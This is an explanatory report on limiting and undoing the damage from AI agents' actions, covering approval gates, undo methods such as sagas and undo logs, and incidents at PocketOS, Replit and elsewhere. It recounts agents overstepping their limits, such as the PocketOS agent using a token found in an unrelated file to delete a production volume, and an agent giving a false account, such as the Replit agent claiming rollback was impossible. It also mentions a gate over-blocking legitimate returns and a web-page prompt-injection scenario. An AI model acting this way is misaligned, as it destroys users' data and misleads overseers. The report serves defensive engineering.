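Scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, POLAR raised the scores of four of the weaker models but lowered those of the two strongest. In retail, it cut gpt-oss-120B's score from 0.46 to 0.21. The retail actions it blocked most often were returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which customers often have good reason to request, so a shop can't reasonably refuse them all.

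Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. One test with Qwen3-8B allowed only exact inverses. The airline entries contain none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Blocking a weak agent's changes may improve its score if leaving the booking alone is often the right answer.

None of this measures harm directly, because nobody labelled which of the 1,745 blocked calls would have caused damage. Kang and colleagues concede that POLAR may be no safer than a trivial blocker. They also built a version that asks the user instead of refusing. It seems a better fit for retail, but they withheld its results because their records conflicted.

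### A label is also a proxy

A reversibility label is a prediction of what would happen if someone tried to undo an action, and even a careful person can get it wrong. The registry rates a git commit R1, but in Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments, the documented way to undo a commit did not restore everything when the agent had made the commit in the middle of a merge.

Labels also go out of date. A new version of a tool may start notifying outsiders, or a company may shorten the time it keeps backups. Neither change alters the tool's name, so a gate that looks tools up by name will keep using the old label.

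The person who supplies a tool's label may also benefit from a particular label. An MCP server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files, so under the standard, applications shouldn't trust hints from untrusted servers. During the design discussion, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use an application could make of a hint it can't trust. If users prefer tools that interrupt them less, even well-meaning suppliers have a reason to choose the milder label when a case is unclear. Labels become less informative once they determine which tools people adopt, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

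Waghmare and Sufi converted suppliers' hints for 481 tools into R classes and compared them with the labels in their own registry. The two differed for 118 tools, partly because MCP has no way to mark an action as compensable. For 20 tools, following the hints would have skipped an approval that the registry requires, and for 41 it would have added one that the registry doesn't require. The registry's labels are drafts, so the comparison doesn't show which were right.

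A label on a single tool doesn't cover the risks of combining it with others. Searching a mailbox may be harmless by itself, but if the agent can also read web pages and send messages, an attacker could use a web page to instruct it to find private emails and send them out. Model Context Protocol therefore suggests that applications track what the agent has already read, as Waghmare and Sufi's gate does, and use network restrictions or a sandbox when they need a guarantee.

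L3M calculates a tool's class from what the tool can touch, which removes the supplier's incentive to understate it. However, this makes the class less precise. A tool that can run any command gets the strictest class, so L3M normally reviews every call to it, including harmless searches. L3M uses a model as the reviewer to save people's time, and the model can suggest that the agent use a safer tool for the same job. L3M asks a person only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree after a short exchange.

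### Do more approvals mean fewer failures?

If an action is irreversible and could do enough damage, even an inattentive reviewer can be worth having. Research on software teams gives less support for approvals in general. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google, has surveyed software professionals about how their organizations release changes and how often those changes fail.

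*Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, used these surveys to compare ways of approving changes. Teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, released changes less often, took longer to deliver them and were slower to restore service after a failure. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better overall. DORA's 2019 report also found no evidence that more formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

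These are correlations in survey answers, so they can't show what would happen if a particular company abolished its board. Organizations with fragile systems may set up boards because their changes often fail. If so, a board could prevent some failures and still leave its organization with an average failure rate.

The finding probably applies best to agents' work that can be undone. A software team can usually reverse a bad release, and the surveys measure how often releases fail, not how much data is permanently lost. They therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent should need approval to delete a company's only backup.

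An outside board may meet days after a change is proposed and know little about it. Most approval prompts go to the user who gave the agent its task, so that person knows the purpose and can answer in seconds. That advantage disappears if the user is asleep or the prompt shows only a cryptic command. An agent that waits overnight for approval causes much the same kind of delay as a board does. If it does other work while it waits, the user has more changes to review in the morning.

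*Accelerate* also offers some support for a narrow gate. It found no correlation between performance and requiring approval only for high-risk changes, such as changes to a database. Developers can make a narrow gate less disruptive by moving irreversible steps to the end of a task. Zhai and colleagues recommend the same change for a different reason, which is to keep agents able to adapt when users change their minds. For example, an agent could draft 200 customer emails and then ask once before sending them. The reviewer would see the actual messages, and any errors found then could be fixed by correcting the drafts.

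### What laws and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The degree of oversight must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

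Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require approval before each action. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. An agent that edits code or books travel would usually fall outside the article.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

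Guidance on AI agents focuses more on individual actions. On May 1, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). As quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, it recommends human approval for actions "where the cost of error is high". Its examples are resetting systems, deleting critical records and sending data out of a network (network egress).

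The examples differ in how reversible they are. Engineers can often recover from a reset, and deleted records may survive in a backup, but nobody can recall data that has left the network. But a rule requiring approval for all network egress, taken literally, would cover every web page an agent opens. A list of approved destinations would address the same risk with far fewer approval prompts.

The Australian agency has since given broader advice. In July, ASD (2026) recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". In August, after an incident involving an agent, ASD (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review, approve and monitor the agents' actions. Someone who had to approve every action might soon stop reading the approval prompts.

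In Singapore's framework, IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agents' work impractical at scale. It asks organizations to choose which points in a task require approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the oversight still works. IMDA also recommends tracking how quickly people respond and how often they overrule the agent. A one-second approval of a long command is a fairly clear warning sign. A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, so an organization could also plant a few harmful requests and count how many of them reviewers refuse.

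## How can an agent's work be undone?

When a mistake gets past every test, reviewer and gate, someone has to undo it. Nearly every way to do that depends on something arranged beforehand, such as a saved copy, a log or a supplier's agreement to give refunds.

### Five methods and what they need

Software engineers used all of these methods long before there were AI agents.

| Method | What someone must store | Who can restore it | How long it works |
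|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copy | The complete earlier state | Anyone who can read the copy and write to the original | Until the copy expires |
| Database transaction | Provisional changes | Whoever controls the open connection, or the database itself after a crash | Until the transaction commits |
| Recoverable deletion | The item and its old location | Anyone with access to the holding area | Until the retention period ends |
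| Undo log | Each change in order, with the value it replaced | Anyone who can read the log and write to everything it covers | While the log exists and nobody has changed the same items since |
| Compensating action | Reference numbers, amounts and the other party's terms | Often only the other party, such as an airline | Until the other party's deadline |

A snapshot, or saved copy, has to exist before the agent acts. When the save failed in Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the software withheld the agent's edit. The snapshot also has to include whatever the agent might destroy, which is sometimes hard to know in advance. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that held unsaved drafts. Text in a plain field came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor didn't come back in any of the three.

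A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If an agent moves ten items of stock between warehouses and the second half of the move fails, the database cancels the first half too. But the database can cancel changes only until the transaction commits, which makes them final. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that lets agents update SQLite, a widely used database program. The tool committed each update before it reported back, so a later command to roll back had nothing to cancel. A developer could make such a tool wait for a reviewer before it commits, but other users might be unable to change the same data during the wait, which is tolerable for a few seconds but not overnight.

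With recoverable deletion, software moves an item to a holding area or marks it as deleted, and erases it only later. This protects data only if the agent can't empty the holding area. An agent that has to free disk space has a reason to empty it, because a file in the trash usually still takes up space.

An undo log is often much smaller than a full copy because it records only what the agent changed. The order in which changes are undone matters. Suppose an agent raises a server's memory limit from 2 to 4 gigabytes and then from 4 to 8. Undoing the latest change first returns the limit to 4 and then to 2. Undoing the earliest change first sets the limit to 2 and then back to 4, which leaves the agent's first change in place.

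Of the five methods, only a compensating action works after an outside company has acted on the agent's request, and the company has to agree to it.

### Booking a trip as a saga

In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a pattern called a saga, for jobs that run too long to be a single transaction. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to AI agents. A saga splits a job into small transactions that each take effect at once, and pairs each one with a compensating transaction. An agent that books a trip might use this sequence:

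1. Book the flight. To compensate, cancel the flight.
2. Reserve the hotel. To compensate, cancel the room.
3. Charge the traveller's card. To compensate, refund the charge.
4. Send a confirmation email. Nothing fully compensates for this.

If a step fails, the agent runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. If the card is declined, it cancels the room and then the flight. If the hotel is full, it cancels only the flight. The reverse order matters because later steps often rely on earlier ones. For example, a refund request may have to quote a hotel booking, so it is safer to request the refund before cancelling the booking.

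The email should come last because nobody can take it back once the traveller has read it. Suppose each of the first three steps fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. If the agent sent the email first, about 14% of travellers would receive a confirmation for a trip that the agent then failed to book. If it sent the email just before charging the card, 5% of the confirmations would be wrong. Sending it last avoids all of these errors, though the airline could still cancel the flight the next day.

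Cancellation fees can also help decide the order of the other steps. Suppose cancelling the flight costs $100 and cancelling the hotel is free. With the same failure rates, booking the flight first costs an average of about $9 per trip in cancellation fees. Booking the hotel first lowers that to about $4.50, because the agent never has to cancel a flight after finding that the hotel is full.

Other people can see and react to a saga's intermediate steps, which a database transaction would normally hide. While the agent waits for the card payment, the hotel may turn away another guest, and cancelling the room later doesn't bring that guest back. Two-phase commit, an older method, avoids this by having every system confirm it is ready before any makes its change final. Chang and Geng note that this takes more coordination and can leave agents stuck waiting. An airline is also unlikely to hold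 up its booking system for one traveller's agent.

### Why a retried payment needs a unique key

Sagas work best when the agent knows whether each step succeeded, but sometimes it can't tell. Suppose the agent asks a payment service to charge $900 and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The service may never have received the request, or it may have charged the card before the reply was lost. If the card was charged and the agent tries again, the traveller pays $1,800. If the agent assumes the charge went through when it didn't, the traveller has no paid booking.

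A unique key, often called an idempotency key, prevents a retry from charging the card twice. The agent's software creates the key before the first attempt and sends it with every retry. The payment service records each key along with the result. When it receives a key it has already processed, it returns the earlier result instead of making a new charge. The payment for a second trip gets a new key, so the service doesn't treat it as a retry.

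Ordinary software should create and store the key, because a language model that writes a new request after an error may well write a new key too. The key also has to survive a reset of the agent's context. Payment services may delete keys after a while, so a retry a month later could still cause a second charge.

Refunds need the same protection. A post on tianpan.co, a personal blog, points out that a compensating step can itself fail and need another attempt. If a refund times out and the agent sends it again without a key, the company might refund the traveller twice.

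### SagaLLM: agents that write their own compensations

Developers normally write a saga's compensations by hand for each application, but in Chang and Geng's system, language models write them. The paper gives the example of a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. After the traveller approves an itinerary, the system makes five bookings: a flight, a hotel, a train, another hotel and a return flight. Each booking has one agent that makes it and another that can reverse it.

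A separate agent checks the results, for example whether the total is still within the budget. The system also logs each step's inputs and outputs, the agent's reasons for it, and what it would take to reverse it. A map of how the bookings depend on each other shows which ones a failure affects, so a problem with the Cologne hotel doesn't necessarily mean cancelling everything.

Having models write the compensations saves developers a lot of work, but this code runs only after something has gone wrong, so ordinary use would rarely reveal a mistake in it. Chang and Geng leave formally verifying it to future work.

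The experiments did not test whether the compensations work. In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared their system with four language models given the same problems directly. The four scheduling problems were based on a family dinner and a wedding. In one, Pat collects two friends from an airport before the wedding photos, and at 1:00 p.m. an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded with a schedule in which Pat left for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40.

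This is a good argument for keeping the log outside the model's context, since an agent that loses track of its actions can't reliably undo them. But the paper describes individual cases and gives no success rates. It also says that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, although its table shows a schedule by OpenAI's o1 in which everyone arrives in time for the photos. Chang and Geng consider that schedule workable but imprecise. None of the problems required an agent to cancel a real booking.

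### STRATUS: undoing failed repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested undo more directly with *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repairs failures in cloud services without human help. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it and a third tries to fix it. If the fix doesn't help, a fourth reverses it by working backward through an undo log.

To decide whether a fix has helped, STRATUS calculates a severity score:

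severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and the severity is infinite if the whole system is down. Each repair attempt has three steps:

1. STRATUS records the current state.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. STRATUS keeps the result if the system is running and the severity is no higher than before. Otherwise it undoes the whole attempt.

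STRATUS compares the severity only at the start and end of an attempt, so an attempt can make things worse for a while. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, an update with a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the earlier state.

Under this rule, no attempt can leave the severity higher than it was at the start, because STRATUS keeps an attempt only if the severity hasn't risen and otherwise restores the earlier state. This holds only if the undo is exact and no other agent changes the system at the same time. STRATUS therefore lets only one agent make changes at a time and rejects any action it can't undo. It can also replace a risky action with a safer one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

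Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. The paper calls the intermediate states "hidden" because other agents don't see them, but a customer would have noticed an order that failed while the severity was 30.

The researchers tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures, and compared it with two versions that lacked some of its features. All three used GPT-4o.

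| Version | Problems solved, out of 13 | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |

STRATUS solved nine of 13 problems when it undid each failed attempt before retrying, but only three when it retried without undoing. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs tend to damage the system further, so without undo each new attempt starts from a worse position. Even with so few problems, the difference is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.05). The benchmark's own agent solved six with the same model, and STRATUS's lead over it could easily be due to chance.

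The results from another benchmark, ITBench, are harder to interpret. STRATUS with GPT-4o solved 9 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. But STRATUS solved eight ITBench problems by restarting the failed components one by one, which worked because the fault-injection software didn't recognize the restarted components and so didn't inject faults into them. Chen and colleagues concede that restarting may not fix lasting faults such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

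STRATUS's severity score is a proxy for the health of the service, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. A repair that disabled a monitoring alert would lower the score, and STRATUS would keep the repair. A repair that deleted customer records without triggering an alert might leave the score unchanged. In both cases, STRATUS could fail to undo the repair even if its undo log worked.

It is also unclear how well this approach works outside simulations. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, says that evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

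### Why a perfect match can still be wrong

A restored file can match its earlier state but lack a colleague's later work, so a match suggests a good recovery but doesn't prove it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of recovery with files, git and SQLite.

In the file experiment, a tool edited a text file and the researchers then tried to remove its edit. Restoring the whole saved copy always removed the edit, but it also erased any later changes to the file. A more cautious method restored the copy only if the file had not changed since the tool's edit. This never erased later changes, but it left the tool's edit in place whenever there were any.

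The third method was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to work out who changed what. When the colleague had later changed a different paragraph, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, it left the file alone so that a person could decide. The results were the same for all four variants of the file, which differed only in their characters and line endings.

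In the git experiment, an agent committed a change, a contributor then committed another, and the researchers ran the usual command to go back one commit. This removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file remained on disk. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented the mistake.

The table compares five recoveries from the file and SQLite experiments.

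| Recovery | Matches the earlier state? | Is the result acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a whole file after a later edit to another paragraph | Yes | No, the later edit is gone |
| Merge the file in the same situation | No | Yes, only the agent's edit is gone |
| Delete a table the agent created, after someone added a row to it | Yes | No, the row is gone |
| Delete a similar table that numbered its rows automatically | No | Probably, only an empty internal table remains |
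| Restore a row the agent changed, after someone changed a different row | No | Yes, both rows are correct |

Checking for an exact match gives the wrong answer in all five cases, though it worked much better when nobody else had made changes. A developer who rewarded exact matches when training an agent to recover systems would teach it to erase colleagues' work.

Waghmare and Sufi recommend checking separately whether the mistake is gone and whether later work has survived. One safeguard for a database is to restore a row only if it still contains the value the agent wrote. In their tests, this preserved changes that someone had made to the row after the agent did.

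These experiments show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Each scenario used only two or four small examples, which the researchers chose to test particular claims. All the later edits happened one at a time, so the results don't show what happens when someone saves a file during the recovery.

### How common is rollback in research on agents?

Researchers have paid much less attention to recovery than to helping agents remember. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, such as memories, permissions and unfinished jobs. They describe rollback as "the rarest capability" in the life cycle of this information.

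Most of the collection is research published between 2023 and 2026. It includes benchmarks, studies of failures and older theoretical work as well as working systems, and many of these works didn't need a rollback mechanism. A low count therefore reflects what researchers have concentrated on and can't be used to estimate how many commercial agents can undo their actions.

Ding and colleagues also use a broader idea of recovery than restoring a file or a database. They ask whether someone can correct both a faulty record in the agent's memory and the decisions that relied on it. Suppose an agent pays an invoice twice because it stored the wrong due date, and the supplier refunds the duplicate. Unless someone corrects the stored date, the agent may make the same payment again next month.

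## Why do rollbacks fail, and what limits the damage then?

A company can have backups, an undo feature and staff who act quickly, and still struggle to reverse a mistake. Four incidents show different ways this happens. The incidents at PocketOS and Replit involved AI agents. Those at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike involved ordinary software, but investigators reconstructed them in much more detail.

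### PocketOS: one request deleted the data and its backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which customers were using. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

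The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it found a mismatched credential, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It looked for a token (a key that lets software give commands to a service) and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed deletions. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

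Railway stored its customers' ordinary backups on the same volume as their data, so the request deleted both. The most recent other copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

Reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost, mainly because they describe different days. On Saturday, Crane wrote that three months of bookings and sign-ups were gone. He had restored the old copy and was helping customers rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary, still lists "significant data loss" as the outcome.

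But on Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was "back up with all their data". Railway's "disaster backups", kept at another site, had survived. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the data was restored about 30 minutes after Cooper got involved.

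PocketOS probably got all its data back, although neither company published a count of the records. Crane confirmed the recovery, and he had little reason to do so if it hadn't happened, because he had attacked Railway in public and contacted lawyers. Customers still had to work through a weekend without the data.

PocketOS could not have counted on this outcome. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same type of request and asked whether any copy survived (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The exchange doesn't show whether anyone checked the disaster backups.

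If restoring the data took 30 minutes but PocketOS was without it for more than 30 hours, most of the delay came from finding out that a usable copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

### Replit: the agent said recovery was impossible

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. It then told him that a rollback wouldn't work.

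Lemkin later posted that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but "the rollback did work", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. Either way, the agent's claim was wrong. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

The false statement didn't destroy anything, but it could have made a recoverable error permanent. Someone who believes the data is gone might rebuild the database from scratch or let the backup expire. A model can answer confidently about a backup it hasn't tested, so its answer doesn't establish whether a restore will work. It is safer to read the provider's documentation, ask its staff and try restoring a copy to a separate location, where a failed attempt can't overwrite anything.

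Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, according to Fortune. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, reports that Replit also gave the agent access to its internal documentation so that it could suggest a rollback. That access should make this mistake less likely. Separating the databases gives stronger protection, because an agent confined to the development copy can't delete the live one, even if it is wrong about whether data can be recovered.

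### Knight Capital: removing the new code made things worse

On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a software error, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the part that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded, and it didn't test the function again.
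2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
3. On August 1, orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which could no longer tell when it had completed an order and kept sending more.
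4. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. The flag then switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of stock short, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own.

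Removing a recent change is usually sensible when a system fails on the day the change goes into use. But Knight restored the old code while orders were still arriving with the flag set, and that code was safe only when no orders had the flag set.

An agent could cause the same problem by updating a program and converting its database to a new format. If a developer then restores only the program, the old version may misread the converted data and damage it. The developer would have to restore both or neither, and restoring both could erase anything customers entered since the update.

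Knight could have limited its losses by disconnecting the order router from the market before looking for the cause. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures for an incident like this, and that staff tried to identify the problem while the system continued to send millions of orders.

### CrowdStrike: crashed computers stayed broken

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty update for Windows at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the update made more than 8 million Windows systems crash and restart repeatedly.

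CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour. This protected computers that hadn't received it yet, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed, and customers needed days to recover. In its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company measured the recovery by how many copies of its software were online compared with the week before. The figure passed 97% by July 24 and reached about 99% by July 29.

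CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of input values. This type of update could use 21, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests and earlier updates accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. The July update required a specific value there, so the software tried to read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

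A program that checked updates before release was also built on the assumption that all 21 values would be available, so it approved the faulty update. CrowdStrike had released four earlier updates of this type without trouble, and cites this as one reason it trusted the new one. But none of those four had used the broken part of the software.

### How the losses add up

A simple formula separates losses that people can reduce by acting quickly from those they can't:

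loss = rate of harm × time until the harm stops + value of what nobody can restore

The rate could be dollars per minute or records per hour. The harm often continues after the agent stops, as it did for PocketOS's customers while they had no bookings.

Knight lost $460 million over 45 minutes, or about $10 million per minute on average. At that rate, disconnecting the router after 10 minutes would have limited the loss to about $100 million. This is a rough estimate, because the loss came from the stocks Knight had accumulated, and their value could keep changing after the orders stopped.

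For PocketOS, stopping the agent after 10 seconds wouldn't have saved anything on the deleted volume. The continuing cost came from working without the data. If PocketOS and its customers lost $2,000 an hour, 30 hours would come to $60,000, compared with $1,000 for the 30 minutes the restoration took. The last term in the formula was probably close to zero for the data itself, because Railway had another copy. Without that copy, the term would have included three months of bookings that nobody could rebuild from other records.

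In the CrowdStrike outage, the formula applies to each crashed computer, whose owner lost more with every hour it was out of use. If the computers crashed at a steady pace, about 100,000 crashed every minute. Withdrawing the update after 8 minutes instead of 78 would then have spared about 90% of the computers, though the other 800,000 or so would still have needed repair.

### When monitoring comes too late

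If harm occurs at a steady rate, the share that monitoring can prevent is

share prevented = 1 − response time / time the harm would otherwise last

A response prevents none of the harm if the harm is complete before the response takes effect. A 10-minute response would have prevented about 78% of Knight's loss but none of a nine-second deletion. A faster alert wouldn't necessarily have helped PocketOS either, because the agent sent a single request and Railway's system then carried out the deletion.

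Monitoring might have helped before the deletion, when the agent searched unrelated files and found a token. An automatic rule could stop an agent that reads a credential it doesn't need. Such a rule is a gate rather than monitoring, because it doesn't depend on a person noticing an alert and responding in time.

A timely warning also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, almost 90 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error that mentioned Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up, but their monitoring tool didn't show the account's limit and couldn't stop new orders.

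### Limits that don't depend on a quick response

A token limited to what the task required would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent had concluded about the volume. Both companies agree that the token the agent used was too powerful. Crane wrote that Railway didn't offer restricted tokens. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

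The restrictions Abdelwahab describes for stored tokens mostly limit where a token works rather than which operations it can perform. A token for the staging environment couldn't have reached the production volume. But PocketOS needed its token to manage domains for its services, so even a narrower version might have had to cover production and might still have allowed deletions. Crane wanted tokens that could be restricted to particular operations. A token restricted to managing domains couldn't have deleted the volume.

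Where people keep credentials also matters because agents can use the ones they find, as agents did in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and the PocketOS agent did. Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands, but a model can disregard such instructions. A server can enforce limits by rejecting a token that lacks permission.

**Separate backups** protect data only if whoever can delete the original can't also delete the copy. Having copies in several places isn't enough. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google deleted a $124 billion fund's cloud systems, including the replicas in another region. The fund avoided losing everything because it had a backup with another company.

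A backup also has to cover the way the data was lost. In another forum post, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway to use the disaster backups that had saved PocketOS. A command inside a running database had deleted this customer's tables but left the storage volume intact. According to the reply marked as the solution, the disaster safeguards didn't cover such cases. An agent that can't delete a volume may still be able to empty the database on it.

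**Delayed deletion** helps only if it applies to every way of deleting something. At the time of the PocketOS incident, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, and Railway emailed the customer a link to restore it. Deletion requests sent directly by software bypassed this delay, and the agent sent one. Railway has since applied the delay to those requests too.

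A 48-hour delay can also be too short. If a mistaken deletion happens at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon, before most office staff return. A company with no weekend cover would need a delay of at least 65 hours, which would last until 9 a.m. on Monday.

**Rate limits** restrict how much an agent can change in a given time. Crane criticized Railway for not having a rate limit, but a limit on the number of requests would have allowed the deletion, because it took only one request. A useful limit has to count what a request affects, such as records or gigabytes. If an agent can delete no more than 50 customer records an hour and someone notices the mistake after four hours, it can have deleted at most 200. A running total also prevents an agent from avoiding the limit by splitting a large deletion into batches. However, staff will have to approve an exception when a large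 deletion is legitimate.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted stocks accumulated, but nothing stopped new orders once the account exceeded it. Knight accumulated positions worth about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would probably have taken effect within seconds. At the same loss rate, about 7%, Knight would have lost around $140,000 on a $2 million position. Orders already sent might have added to that loss, and a stop could also have blocked legitimate trades, because the account held positions from several sources.

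### Why companies need to practise restoring data

A company can't tell whether a backup works just by checking that it exists. Voss describes how a command at GitLab, which hosts software projects, erased 300 gigabytes from the main database in two seconds. Staff tried the backups one after another, and none worked. The script that made daily copies had stopped working some time earlier without anyone noticing.

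GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot that someone had made that day for unrelated work, but copying it back took about 18 hours. The company still lost six hours of changes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. As at PocketOS, the recovered data came from a copy that staff hadn't expected to use.

Regular practice restores would reveal a broken backup while the original data still exists. They would also show how long a restore takes, who has the authority to start it and how old the copy is. If a company makes one backup a day, even a successful restore loses up to 24 hours of changes. A practice restore should use a separate location. It should also include ordinary tasks, such as logging in and opening recent records, because a correctly copied file can still contain an unusable database.

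### Releasing a change to 1% of users first

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small group first and releases it more widely only if nothing goes wrong. Before the crash, CrowdStrike did this for new versions of its main software, but not for the kind of smaller update that caused it. It now sends those updates to successively larger groups, waits at each step and withdraws them if problems appear.

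A staged release could have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's July fault because computers crashed soon after they received the update. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the roughly 8 million systems that crashed, about 80,000 would have failed, and staff could have stopped the release before it reached the others.

Other faults are harder to catch. Suppose an agent writes an update to a billing system with 1 million users, and the company releases the update to 10,000 of them for one day. The table shows the results for faults that affect users independently and for a fault that appears only on the 30th day.

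| Who the fault harms | Average number harmed in the first group | Chance that at least one case appears | Number harmed by a full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at once | 10,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 10 |
| Everyone, after 30 days | 0 | 0% | 1,000,000 |

Even if a case appears, the company may not recognize it. Ten extra complaints would be hard to spot in a group that normally sends about 50 a day, because the daily number would already typically vary by about seven. If the company finds no harmed users in the first group, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a full release could harm 300 people.

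Enlarging the first group is an inefficient way to find rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 1 user in 100,000, the company would have to include about 300,000 users. On average, the fault would harm three of them, out of the ten it would harm in a full release. If the harm is a wrong bill that the company can correct, three cases may be acceptable. If the harm is a leaked medical record, the company needs another way to find the fault before anyone uses the update.

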